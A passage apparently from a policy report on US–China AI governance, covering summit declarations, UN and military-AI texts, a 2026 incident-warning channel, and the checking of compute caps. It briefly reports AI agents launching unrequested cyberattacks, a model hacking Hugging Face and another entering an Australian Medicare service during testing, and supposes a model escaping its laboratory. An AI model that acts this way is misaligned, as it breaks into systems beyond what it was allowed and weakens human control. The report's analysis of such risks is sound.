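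Neither company gave up restraint altogether. In April 2026, Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from general release but let selected partners use it, which is about the best public example of the Seoul promise in practice. In November it delayed its next pretraining run, though no pledge required it to. The commitments may have helped make such decisions normal, but it's hard to show that they caused any of them.

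### From Paris to New Delhi

France hosted the next summit on February 10 and 11, 2025, and changed its name from a "safety" summit to an "action" summit. About 60 countries, including China, signed the *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet*, but the United States and Britain did not.

The United States declined to sign the Paris summit's statement, even though it didn't demand restraint. The signatories wanted AI to be accessible, trustworthy and sustainable, and agreed to keep studying its effects on jobs and energy use. They praised the Bletchley and Seoul summits and noted the voluntary commitments made there, but the statement didn't include the thresholds that the Seoul ministers had hoped to propose. Vance attacked heavy regulation in his speech at the summit. Britain, which also didn't sign, objected instead that the statement lacked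 practical clarity about global governance and didn't deal enough with national security. Amodei called the summit a missed opportunity.

Both the United States and China endorsed the declaration from the next summit, held in New Delhi in February 2026. Negotiations overran, delaying the text from Friday to late Saturday, according to Fortune (2026). Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) lists 86 countries and two international organisations as endorsers. Others joined afterwards, bringing the total to 91, according to Vikaspedia (2026), an Indian government information site.

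By then safety had become one subject among several. CADE's *AI Impact Summit in New Delhi adopts declaration* (2026) describes a text mainly about sharing the benefits of AI, with seven pillars, or "chakras". The signatories called secure and trustworthy AI "foundational to building trust and maximizing societal and economic benefits", which makes safety sound like a condition for selling more AI. This is far from the language of "catastrophic harm", and *Global AI Summit Shows Optimism* (2026) welcomes the shift away from "theoretical hazards".

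Governments toned down their warnings about AI just as the evidence for those warnings was getting stronger. Anthropic introduced Mythos Preview two months after the summit, and by the summer OpenAI's agents had launched cyberattacks that nobody had requested.

The declaration contained no concrete commitments, and the signatories stressed respect for national sovereignty. This probably explains why the Trump administration could accept it a year after refusing the Paris statement.

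### Two resolutions at the United Nations

In 2024 the United States and China each led a non-binding resolution on AI in the UN General Assembly, and each co-sponsored the other's. The American resolution, which the Assembly adopted by consensus in March, was about safe and trustworthy AI for sustainable development and had more than 120 co-sponsors. The Chinese resolution, in July, was about helping poorer countries build up their own AI and had more than 140. Both resolutions leave out military AI.

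The exchange was friendly, but the two governments had not necessarily agreed on what the words meant. China's resolution in the Assembly called for a "fair, open, inclusive and non-discriminatory business environment" for AI, which a Chinese diplomat could easily read as a criticism of American chip controls. The United States kept those controls while supporting the resolution.

The co-sponsorship didn't last, either. In August 2025 the Assembly set up an independent scientific panel on AI to assess evidence, with no power to regulate. In February 2026 the United States was one of only two countries to vote against appointing the panel's members.

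### Military AI

Governments discuss weapons at a separate series of meetings, the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). The United States and China both signed the first summit's short call to action in The Hague in February 2023.

The second summit, in Seoul in September 2024, produced a longer and more specific text. The Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada's *U.S.-China Competition Looms Large at Seoul Summit* (2024) describes a "Blueprint for Action" on human oversight, risk assessment and compliance with international law. The signatories also agreed that people should make the key decisions on using nuclear weapons, according to AFP's *China refuses to sign agreement to ban AI from controlling nuclear weapons* (2024). About 60 countries, including the United States, supported the blueprint. China attended but didn't sign, and neither did India or Israel.

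Arthur Herman of the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, told Fox News that China's decision probably reflected a general opposition to signing such agreements. That can't be the whole explanation, since China had signed at The Hague and at Bletchley. China didn't reject the principle about nuclear weapons either, since two months later, in direct talks with President Biden, Xi agreed that humans should control the decision to use them. China was evidently willing to make this promise to the United States, but not as one signatory to a long document that other countries had drafted.

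Neither the United States nor China signed at the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026. Only 35 of the 85 countries there accepted its 20 principles, which included human responsibility for AI weapons, clear chains of command and thorough testing. Ruben Brekelmans, the Dutch defence minister, said that governments faced a prisoner's dilemma, because they wanted responsible limits but didn't want to restrict themselves while their adversaries carried on.

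Over three years, the two countries both signed only the first of these three texts. The texts became more specific, which suggests that vagueness helped the first gain both signatures. But there are only three cases, and the American government changed between the second and the third.

### The Security Council hears the companies

Unlike the summits, the UN Security Council can pass resolutions that bind every member state. It has discussed AI repeatedly without using that power. Britain convened its first formal meeting on AI in July 2023 and the United States its second in December 2024, according to Security Council Report's *September 2025 Monthly Forecast* (2025). Speakers at another debate in September 2025 called AI a "double-edged sword", according to the United Nations' summary, *Innovation Must Serve Humanity*. *Aware but Unwired* (2026), a study from New York University's Center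 on International Cooperation, records a further informal dialogue on September 2, 2026.

Three weeks later, on September 23, France convened the first meeting specifically about the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. The speakers included Amodei, Altman, Clément Delangue, who runs the AI company Hugging Face, and Bengio, now co-chair of the UN's scientific panel. *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Bengio called for governments to license frontier AI. Licensing would require companies to get permission before going ahead, reversing the Seoul arrangement, under which they judge themselves.

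*The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) describes a sequence of agreements that Amodei proposed. Countries would start with small agreements that all of them could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, then build systems for verifying each other's commitments, and then set up a global system for alerting one another to dangerous incidents. Amodei also wanted common standards for testing models, according to ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026).

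The first step is easy because it adds little to existing obligations. The United States and China both belong to the Biological Weapons Convention, which already bans biological weapons. The UN Security Council's Resolution 1540 of 2004 also obliges every state to keep them away from non-state groups. A new ban could still be useful if it made governments responsible for what their companies' models help people do. In September 2025, Trump promised the UN General Assembly that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the convention with an AI verification system.

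The second step is much harder, as the Biological Weapons Convention illustrates. It has been in force since 1975 and still has no inspectors. Countries can fully agree that something is terrible and still refuse to let foreigners check that they aren't doing it. If the same happened with AI, Amodei's sequence would stop after a promise that the main powers had already made.

Altman instead emphasized the need for fast, shared reporting of incidents. He also told the Council that OpenAI had slowed its own development before and would do so again. Roytburg observes that this undercuts the industry's usual claim to be trapped in a race. The two claims conflict less than they seem to, because a company that can't leave a race can still slow down briefly. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei asks UN Security Council to back a ban* that Amodei said Anthropic would slow down as much as it needed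 to make sure each model it released was safe. That promise doesn't cover models that a company trains and uses only in private.

Delangue disagreed with both of them and thought the concentration of AI in a few companies and countries was a bigger risk than powerful AI. OpenAI's models had hacked his company that summer. When his staff tried to defend themselves with closed American models, the models' safeguards blocked them, so they used an open-weight Chinese model instead. Analysts quoted in PBS News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026) suspected that the two larger companies wanted public favour and a chance to set the terms of their own safety rules.

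### What the governments answered

Jean-Noël Barrot, the French foreign minister, came closest to backing a slowdown. According to *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对* (尚 and 谭, 2026), he said the development of AI's abilities had to keep pace with people's ability to understand, assess and control the risks. Taken literally, that would mean holding development back whenever safety research fell behind. Ed Miliband, the British foreign secretary, said Britain would use its 2027 leadership of the G20 group of large economies to seek a single set of global standards.

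The United States refused. Trump had told the General Assembly the day before that he rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. In the Council, his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, said that worries about control were "not a reason to pause its further development". Kratsios wanted each country to make its own rules and warned against letting international dialogue become global governance, as Anadolu Ajansı reported in *ABD'li yetkili, "süper yapay zekaya" yönelik küresel kontrol mekanizmasına karşı olduklarını belirtti* (2026).

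China's ambassador, Fu Cong, sounded far more open to international rules. He called AI "a shared asset for all humanity" and warned against great powers seeking "digital hegemony", according to The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026). China also wanted technology companies to accept public regulation and oversight. But Fu asked for development and safety to be weighted equally, and for more open-source cooperation. None of these proposals would require a Chinese company to slow down, and more open-source AI would make a slowdown harder to enforce.

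Pakistan's foreign minister agreed that humans must keep control of AI, but Pakistan also warned the Council against using safety as a reason to deny countries technology. Negotiators of a future pause treaty would probably have to address this objection. Roytburg reads it as a reference to American chip controls. Pakistan is a founding member of China's new AI organisation, but its complaint still deserves an answer. Amodei's essay earlier that month had asked for both a slower pace on safety grounds and an end to advanced chip sales to China, so a suspicious government had some basis for connecting the two. Countries with no frontier companies would also get little from a treaty that restricted chips, unless it gave them access to AI another way.

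Gold (2026), in *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety*, contrasts Trump's attitude even with Xi's. That is fair as a description of tone, but the United States was not alone in its view of who should make the rules. Russia's representative also wanted states to decide on controls at national level and said that any dialogue should rest on consensus. The United States and Russia can each veto a Security Council resolution, so a binding one has no chance while either holds this view. China also has a veto, and Fu's support for global governance has never been tested by a draft resolution that would limit Chinese training runs.

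### What the signatures are worth

One reason for optimism is that the two governments keep describing the danger in similar words. Both signed a warning about catastrophic harm in 2023, and in 2026 Bessent and Xi both said that humans must stay in charge. The similar language seems to reflect some shared worry, at least among the officials who deal with the technology. In China's case, TC260's frameworks are further evidence of that worry.

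Sceptics reply that the United States and China agreed only when nothing was required of them, and the record mostly supports this. China signed the Bletchley declaration but not the Seoul ministers' statement, which discussed thresholds. Both countries endorsed the New Delhi text, which committed them to nothing, but in the same month neither would sign the principles on military AI.

But this account is too simple, because none of the texts they refused was binding either. The United States turned down the Paris statement, which would have required almost nothing of it, and China accepted a nuclear principle in direct talks after refusing to sign it in Seoul. It seems to have mattered who wrote a text and who else was present, as well as what the text required. American policy also changed with the president. The Biden administration signed or supported every text in the table that came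 up during its term, while the Trump administration has endorsed one of three.

So we can't learn from the summits whether either country would accept a real limit, since nobody has offered them one. For the same reason, the signatures do little to build trust. In the earlier example, Beijing thinks there is a 40% chance that Washington is trustworthy. Suppose a trustworthy government would sign a declaration like New Delhi's 95% of the time and an untrustworthy one 90% of the time. A signature should then raise Beijing's estimate to only about 41%, compared with 73% when Washington paused first.

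A duty to report incidents would be more informative than a signature, because honest reporting, unlike signing, has a downside for a government. Altman asked the Security Council for that kind of reporting, and Kratsios rejected new global structures at the same meeting. Yet Bessent had already proposed a channel for reporting AI incidents to the Chinese government that week. The Trump administration apparently objects much less to making such a promise to one rival than to the whole world.

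## What Washington and Beijing have agreed in direct talks

By early December 2026, the United States and China had publicly agreed on three things about AI in direct talks. In 2024 they affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. In September 2026 they agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and set up a channel to warn each other of incidents. Neither government had promised to pause, slow or cap anything. ChinaTechNews.com's *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) describes the new dialogue as coming "without a commitment to slow AI development".

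The two governments don't publish transcripts, so outsiders rely on readouts and what officials tell reporters. The table compares the accounts of six meetings.

| Meeting | In both accounts | Only in the American account | Only in the Chinese account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woodside, November 2023 | Officials will hold talks on AI | The talks are meant to reduce the risks of advanced AI | AI is one of several fields for dialogue and cooperation |
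| Geneva, May 2024 | A constructive exchange about AI's risks | Concern about China's misuse of AI | Objections to American restrictions; a leading role for the UN |
| Lima, November 2024 | Humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons | – | – |
| New York, September 2026 | Officials discussed AI | A proposed system for reporting incidents | This was the first AI dialogue within the trade talks |
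| Washington, September 2026 | A dialogue and an incident channel | A joint decision to call AI "super intelligence" | – |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Some form of human control | No major military action without a human | Human control of AI in general |

### From Woodside to Lima

Biden and Xi met in Woodside, California, on November 15, 2023, two weeks after the Bletchley summit. They announced that their officials would hold talks on AI. They announced no promise to keep AI out of autonomous weapons and the control of nuclear warheads, though the press had reported beforehand that they would make one. They also restored high-level contact between their armed forces, most of which Beijing had broken off in August 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan.

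The AI talks took six months to arrange and were held in Geneva on a single day, May 14, 2024. Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council and Seth Center of the State Department led the American team. Yang Tao, who ran the Chinese foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania, led the Chinese team, which also included people from the science and industry ministries and the internet regulator. American officials said in advance that they didn't expect a joint statement and wouldn't negotiate over their technology restrictions.

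Each side explained how it approached AI risk and then complained about the other. The Americans raised the misuse of AI, "including by the PRC", and the Chinese objected to American restrictions on their AI industry. Neither complaint was about losing control of AI, the danger that had supposedly brought them together. The teams could also do little about each other's complaints, because Yang's department doesn't run Chinese surveillance and Chhabra had no mandate to discuss chips. The meeting ended without a joint statement or a date for another, and no second round took place before Biden left office.

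The two leaders achieved more in Lima on November 16, 2024, when they affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Both governments published this statement and another about developing military AI prudently and responsibly.

The promise was easy in some ways, because the United States had already made human control its policy in 2022 and there was no public sign that China planned anything else. But China still chose to agree on this point after suspending nuclear arms control talks that July in protest at American weapons sales to Taiwan. The promise is narrow. A president could keep it and still order a launch because an AI had wrongly reported incoming missiles, and neither government can check how the other's warning systems work.

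### AI joins the trade talks

AI returned to the agenda when Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. During the visit, Bessent told CNBC that the two delegations were discussing guardrails and would set up a protocol of best practices to keep non-state groups from exploiting the most powerful models (Lawder, 2026, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*). He also said that keeping the US lead was "of utmost importance" and that Beijing wanted to talk because of that lead.

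That resembles Anthropic's argument that a lead gives Washington bargaining power. It may be partly true, but Beijing had also agreed to talks in 2023, and its regulators were already worried about losing control of AI. The protocol was also slow to appear. Six months later, Bessent was still saying that he expected an exchange of best practices.

The next talks took place in New York over the weekend of September 19 and 20, 2026, to prepare for Xi's visit to Washington. After meeting He Lifeng, Bessent told reporters that the United States had proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security. Bessent wanted the relationship to move "from opaque to more transparency", according to ABC News' *Bessent: US proposes AI incident alert system* (2026). Xinhua reported only that the two men had discussed issues "relating to AI". Stanciuc (2026) reported in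 *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that the talks did not cover chip export controls and that Beijing had not yet said whether it accepted the proposal.

The New York talks were the eighth round of US–China economic and trade consultations but the first to include AI. The Chinese commerce ministry said the two sides had held their first AI dialogue "under the China-US economic and trade consultation mechanism", according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Some reports called it the first US–China dialogue on AI, overlooking the earlier one in Geneva.

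Diplomats and security officials ran the Geneva talks, while Bessent, the treasury secretary, and He, the vice-premier responsible for the economy, ran the New York talks. Bessent and He negotiate with each other regularly and are closer to their presidents than Chhabra and Yang were. Within a week of their meeting, the American proposal had become an agreement between the leaders.

But putting AI into the trade talks exposes the AI dialogue to trade disputes. In September the leaders extended their tariff truce by only two months. If the truce collapses, the AI dialogue could stop too, since Beijing tends to suspend useful talks to protest about other issues, as it did in 2022 and 2024. And although economic officials are the natural people to trade chip controls for restraint, chips were not open to negotiation in New York, just as they had not been in Geneva. China therefore still cannot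 use the AI talks to pursue its main grievance about AI, the chip controls.

### The September agreement

Xi visited Washington from September 23 to 25. In his opening remarks, he said the two countries had "both the capability and responsibility" to manage AI for good and keep it under human control, according to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026). The White House published the results late on Friday, September 25, in a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), and the Chinese State Council published its own text the next day.

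*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* quotes two passages on AI that are almost identical. In both, the two countries establish a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits" and agree to establish "a bilateral communication channel" for incidents. So there is little doubt about what they agreed. It clearly requires little of them, since a government can exchange views indefinitely without changing what its companies do.

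The White House said both governments would call the technology "super intelligence" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*), but the State Council's text uses only "AI". The difference does no harm while the two sides are only talking, but if they ever write rules, they will have to agree on one meaning so that each knows what the other must report.

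They also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces. The Chinese foreign ministry's one-page statement gave few details, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). Reports of "minimum guardrails" for AI remain unconfirmed. The phrase doesn't appear in the AI passage of either September text or in Xinhua's readout from Shenzhen two months later.

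Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, thought the emphasis on working-level contact and crisis management could produce more durable stability than friendship between two leaders could. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University was more doubtful, telling ABC News that both governments wanted to avoid a catastrophe but also valued AI for global competition, which made it "very difficult to take aggressive action together". Both may be right, since small steps might still last. But Wang's hope depends on working-level officials having something to do, and two months later neither government had named those officials.

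The details were apparently still undecided in October. *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China* (Brown, 2026) described the system as an American proposal a week after the White House announced an agreement on it. Perhaps Bessent gave the interview before the summit, or perhaps the leaders agreed to have a channel before anybody had worked out what it would do.

On October 23, China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, said the two countries should "jointly discuss globally applicable rules and standards", according to Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026). The Trump administration rejects global rules, so the two governments can begin with the same meetings but will disagree about what the meetings should achieve.

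### From New York to Shenzhen

Bessent gave the fullest American account of the dialogue in a speech in New York on November 10. He expected the two sides to compare how they tested advanced models before release and how they kept human judgment in command. He also expected them to set up a direct channel for promptly warning each other of serious incidents involving their models, according to Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026). He also said Americans should "harbor no illusions" about the differences between the countries, The Straits Times reported in *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

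Xinhua's report on the same speech, *U.S. officials, experts urge continued efforts toward steady, constructive relations with China* (Shi and Liu, 2026), mentioned a dialogue to guard against shared risks and prevent misunderstandings, but not the testing or the channel. China had already confirmed the channel in September, so its absence from a short news story means little. The omission of the testing may mean more, because China's public summary of the agreement didn't include it either and only Bessent had put it on the agenda.

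Comparing tests would do more for a future slowdown than anything else on Bessent's list. If the two countries wanted to hold back models above some level of danger, they would need to measure danger in roughly the same way. The Shanghai AI Laboratory's tests would give them a starting point, if Beijing agrees to the comparison.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. The next day Bessent said they had agreed that humans "should always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes, and that AI shouldn't act autonomously in major military actions. He called this result "very important". But Xinhua's readout, reproduced in *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026), doesn't mention an agreement on military AI. In it, Xi says the two countries should coordinate against AI's security risks and ensure that AI "always remains under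 human control". Trump calls for more cooperation in farm products, energy and super intelligence.

Bessent may still be right, because readouts leave out a good deal. Xi had accepted human control over nuclear weapons in Lima, and a leader who wants all AI under human control would presumably want that for military AI too. But both governments published the Lima promise, while only the Americans published this one. Bessent also had a reason to make a general remark by Xi sound firmer than it was, because he was describing the achievements of a trip that had produced no announced deal on tariffs.

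The leaders probably did say something of this kind to each other. But until Beijing says so publicly, other governments can't hold China to it, and neither can Chinese officers who want to argue for a human check on a new weapon.

Even the American version is unclear. Bessent described it in two ways in the same interview, according to AsiaOne. If humans must be involved in "any" military decision an AI makes, a drone could not choose its own target. If they must be involved only before anyone launches a "major military operation", a drone could choose thousands of targets once a person had approved the operation. Warships in both navies already carry guns that can fire at incoming missiles automatically, because a sailor would be too slow. Neither navy is likely to give those up, so the second version is more plausible. It would help prevent an accidental war but do little to restrain AI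 in a war that people had chosen to fight.

### The November exchange and the meeting in Miami

The two governments said in September that they would hold their next AI exchange by or in November. They had not announced a date by November 17, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The leaders met two days later and both spoke about AI, but there seem to be no reports of a separate session between officials after that.

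It is unclear whether the exchange happened. Officials may have met privately in Shenzhen, the governments may regard the presidents' conversation as the exchange, or they may have missed the date. Missing it would be a bad start for a dialogue whose only firm commitment was to meet again, but not a disaster, since the Geneva talks took six months to arrange.

Trump and Xi were due to meet for the fourth time that year in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami. Tariff cuts on about $30 billion of goods in each direction and the fate of the trade truce were left for that meeting. AI had no announced place on the agenda. In Shenzhen, however, they had agreed to draw up an action plan for what Xi calls a "constructive China-U.S. relationship of strategic stability". The White House used the same phrase after the May summit, in *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026).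 "Strategic stability" is a term from nuclear diplomacy for a balance in which neither side is tempted to strike first. If the two governments mean the term in this sense, the action plan would be a natural place to say how AI could upset that balance.

### What would count as an incident

Neither government has said publicly which events it would report through the incident channel. In September, Bessent described them as incidents that could affect national security, but in November he described a different set of events, serious incidents involving a country's own models.

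| Event | Could affect national security | Serious incident involving the sender's own model |
|---|---|---|
| An American company's AI agent breaks into a Chinese hospital network | Yes | Yes |
| Criminals attack an American port with a downloaded Chinese model | Yes | Yes, but Beijing may not know about it |
| A model copies itself out of a laboratory and disappears | Perhaps | Yes |
| Tests show that an unreleased model can break into foreign power grids | Yes | No, because nothing has happened yet |

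The last row is the most relevant to slowing AI. A government that learned its rival had such a model could prepare its defences, but it would also learn that it was behind and might speed up. Neither government is likely to reveal such a test result voluntarily, so the channel will probably deal with accidents after they begin.

An accident shows how difficult the threshold could be. During an internal training and evaluation exercise in June 2026, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian Medicare statistics service. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. Australia's government learned of the breach only in September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

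If the service had been Chinese, an American official might have thought the event too minor to report. An official in Beijing would probably have disagreed after discovering an American AI inside a government health system and having heard nothing about it for three months. The reporting threshold must therefore reflect how an event looks to the affected country, as well as how much damage it does.

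The two governments could agree on a list of examples instead of a definition. They might promise to report any case in which a model gets into a computer system in the other country without permission, whatever it does there. This rule is narrow, but an official could apply it in a few minutes without judging how serious the event was.

### Who would send the warning

How soon a government can send a warning depends on how quickly its companies report to it. A California law in force since January 2026 gives large developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. Chinese rules in force since November 2025 require network operators to report serious cybersecurity incidents within four hours, or one hour if critical infrastructure is involved. But the Chinese rules are about damage to networks, so a laboratory whose model had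 started to misbehave without damaging a network might not think they applied.

An AI agent working at machine speed can do a great deal of harm in 15 days. A useful channel would therefore need a domestic rule requiring companies to tell their own government within hours of finding that a model has entered a foreign system. Washington could adopt such a rule without negotiating with Beijing, and would also learn more about its own laboratories.

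The governments would then have to decide who answers. Engineers at a cybersecurity agency could identify the model and block its connections, but they couldn't promise that the attack was an accident. A president's office could give that assurance but would have to ask the engineers what was happening. Bessent's Treasury negotiated the channel but doesn't test AI models or defend hospital networks. The simplest arrangement might be a technical desk that is always open and must bring in senior officials when an event could look like an attack.

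### What a warning would prove

A warning is mainly meant to stop one government from mistaking an accident for an attack. EconoTimes cites an article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* by Christopher LaRoche, who says the two countries have no shared criteria for when to give notice and no common understanding of how to respond, and worries that one side could misread a technical event as an attack. But a government that had launched an attack might also call it an accident.

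A warning is much stronger evidence of an accident if it comes before any damage. Suppose an AI built in China is about to disrupt American power stations, and Washington initially considers an accident and an attack equally likely. Suppose also that there is a 60% chance Beijing would notice an accident and give a warning before any damage, but only a 5% chance it would give one before an attack, because that would help the defenders. An early warning should then raise Washington's estimate of the chance of an accident from 50% to about 92%.

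Now suppose Beijing calls only after the blackout has started. It would call the blackout an accident perhaps 90% of the time if it was one and 80% of the time if it wasn't, so the call raises Washington's estimate that it was an accident to only 53%. These percentages are invented. A late message would be more convincing if it were also a costly signal, for example by revealing which servers the model was using or how to shut it down.

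The channel could also make things worse. With the same numbers, if the channel exists and no early warning comes, Washington should lower its estimate of the chance of an accident from 50% to about 30%. But Beijing might have said nothing because the company hadn't noticed the escape or was afraid to admit it. American officials would need to know how often that happens before giving much weight to a missing warning. The people who run the channel could help by meeting regularly to explain how quickly each country's companies report and where the gaps in their reporting are.

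Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution suggests starting with limited exchanges of non-sensitive technical information, though he warns that distrust could hinder them. The two countries might begin by reviewing a past incident whose details are already public. Each side could say when it would have sent a warning and how it would have responded to one. If their answers differed widely, they would find out before a real emergency.

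### The record of earlier hotlines

Washington and Beijing have had a hotline between their leaders since 1998 and another between their defence ministries since 2008. They have often had trouble using such links when they most needed them.

In April 2001, before the defence line existed, a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance plane near Hainan. The Chinese pilot died, and the American plane made an emergency landing on the island with 24 people aboard. American diplomats and commanders spent hours trying to reach anyone in Beijing who would talk to them. Twenty years later, Kurt Campbell, who coordinated Asia policy in Biden's White House, said that when the United States had tried its hotline with China, the phone had rung for hours in an empty room.

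The Chinese military also left American calls unanswered during the crisis over Pelosi's visit in August 2022, and the defence minister declined a call about the balloon in 2023. By the Pentagon's count in May 2023, China had refused or ignored more than a dozen requests for high-level contact since 2021.

Calls may go unanswered partly because a Chinese officer can't say much until the party leadership has settled on a position, so it may be safest for him not to pick up. The reluctance is also partly deliberate. Some Chinese strategists compare crisis hotlines to seat belts for a reckless driver, because they think the United States would patrol near China's coast more boldly if it could always resolve a collision by phone. Beijing could similarly object that a warning channel for AI might make it easier for American companies to take risks with their agents, since Washington could apologise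 for the results.

Some calls have worked. In October 2020 American intelligence suggested that China feared an imminent American attack. General Mark Milley, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, called his counterpart, Li Zuocheng, to say that none was coming, and he called again in January 2021 after the riot at the US Capitol. After Biden and Xi restored military contacts at Woodside, the two defence ministers spoke in April 2024, and in September the American commander in the Pacific held a video call with the general in charge of China's Southern Theatre Command.

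Most of those later calls were scheduled in advance during a calm period, so they're weak evidence about what would happen in a crisis. Milley's calls are better evidence, and they suggest that Chinese officers will answer when the caller has something reassuring to tell them. An AI warning might be more like Milley's calls than the call about the balloon. Beijing would have more reason to pick up if the warning was about an escaped model, because it could use the information to protect its own hospitals.

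The nearest precedent for the AI channel is a civilian dialogue on cybercrime, which Barack Obama and Xi agreed to set up in September 2015. It was to meet regularly and have a hotline for problems that arose when one country asked the other for help. Officials held several rounds over the next two years, but the dialogue lapsed as relations worsened. The 2026 arrangement also combines a dialogue with a hotline, and it depends just as heavily on two presidents getting along.

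A written message would avoid some of these problems. Nobody would have to find a general who is allowed to speak, and engineers could start on the technical details while their superiors decided what to reply. The governments could also agree that acknowledging a message concedes nothing, so that an official could confirm receipt without waiting for a political decision.

Washington and Beijing could also practise using their hotline. Operators in Washington and Moscow have traditionally tested theirs every hour, so that each side knows the other is there. By mid-November 2026, Washington and Beijing had not said who would staff either end of their line.

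## Whether a pause could be checked and enforced

The incident channel relies on each government to report its own accidents, but a pause couldn't rely on self-reporting, because a government that meant to cheat would report that it had paused. The two governments would need a limit that each could check in the other's country, and a government that cheated would have to lose more than it gained.

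### Capping compute

Compute is the easiest part of AI to cap because it leaves physical traces. Large training runs need thousands of specialised chips, which are expensive, use a lot of electricity and come from a handful of factories. Based on figures from MIRI's treaty drafters, a run of 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in California's AI safety law, would take about 6,400 Nvidia H100 chips running at full capacity for six months.

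But developers keep finding ways to get more out of the same compute. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated how fast this happens. They placed 179 models on a single scale of capability, using 1,324 scores from 38 benchmarks, and fitted a simple equation:

*C* = *k* log *F* + *b*

Here *C* is a model's capability, *F* is the compute used to train it, *k* measures how much extra compute helps, and *b* measures the quality of the methods. Among the leading models, *b* rose by about 0.297 a year, and *k* averaged 0.168. The compute needed for a given capability therefore fell each year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6.

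A cap meant to hold capability steady has to fall just as fast. The table starts from a cap of 10²⁶ operations.

| Yearly improvement in methods | Cap after one year | Cap after two years | H100s needed to reach the two-year cap in six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | About 710 |
| 6-fold | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | About 180 |
| 20-fold | 5 × 10²⁴ | 2.5 × 10²³ | 16 |

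The threefold figure is an older estimate, which both MIRI's drafters and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) use. Ho and colleagues get the twentyfold figure from Meta's Llama 3.1 models alone, and they are suspicious of it. Their full range runs from no improvement to fiftyfold. Negotiators therefore couldn't write a reliable schedule of reductions into a treaty. Somebody would have to keep re-estimating the rate, and each government would have a stake in the result.

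A falling cap also makes inspection harder, since 180 chips are much easier to hide than 6,400. But the cap might not have to fall quite so far. Ho and colleagues assume that methods improve at the same rate at every scale, but Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, points out that many innovations help large training runs but do little for small ones. On the other hand, methods may improve faster now that AI does some of the research. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, thinks a burst of breakthroughs in training algorithms could come as early as 2027, according to Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*.

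In December 2026 Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed that most Claude models released that year had taken less than 10²⁶ operations to train, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). A ban on runs above 10²⁶ would have allowed all of these models. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that relying on this threshold alone had also left the Hugging Face incident outside regulation, IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reported. Since June Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10²⁵ for large developers. It expects the change to cover more of its own models than its competitors', because it thinks it trains more efficiently.

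The forum user backslashN (2026, *backslashN's Shortform*) called the disclosure "really bad news" for agreements that rely on checking compute, because computers too small for anyone to monitor might soon be enough to train a dangerous model. Another user replied that the word "most" means Anthropic's strongest models could have used more compute. If they did, a cap of 10²⁶ would still have stopped the most capable models in 2026, though it might not have kept working for long.

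An equal cap also favours the country with better algorithms. It would cancel most of the American advantage in chips but leave any advantage in algorithms intact, so both countries would have another reason to guard their algorithms closely.

### Capping what a model can do

*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) proposes measuring a model's perplexity instead of the computers used to train it. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen, so better models have lower perplexity. A model with a perplexity of 10 is as unsure of the next word, on average, as if it had to choose among ten equally likely words. A limit on how low perplexity could go would automatically account for better pretraining methods, which a compute cap can't do.

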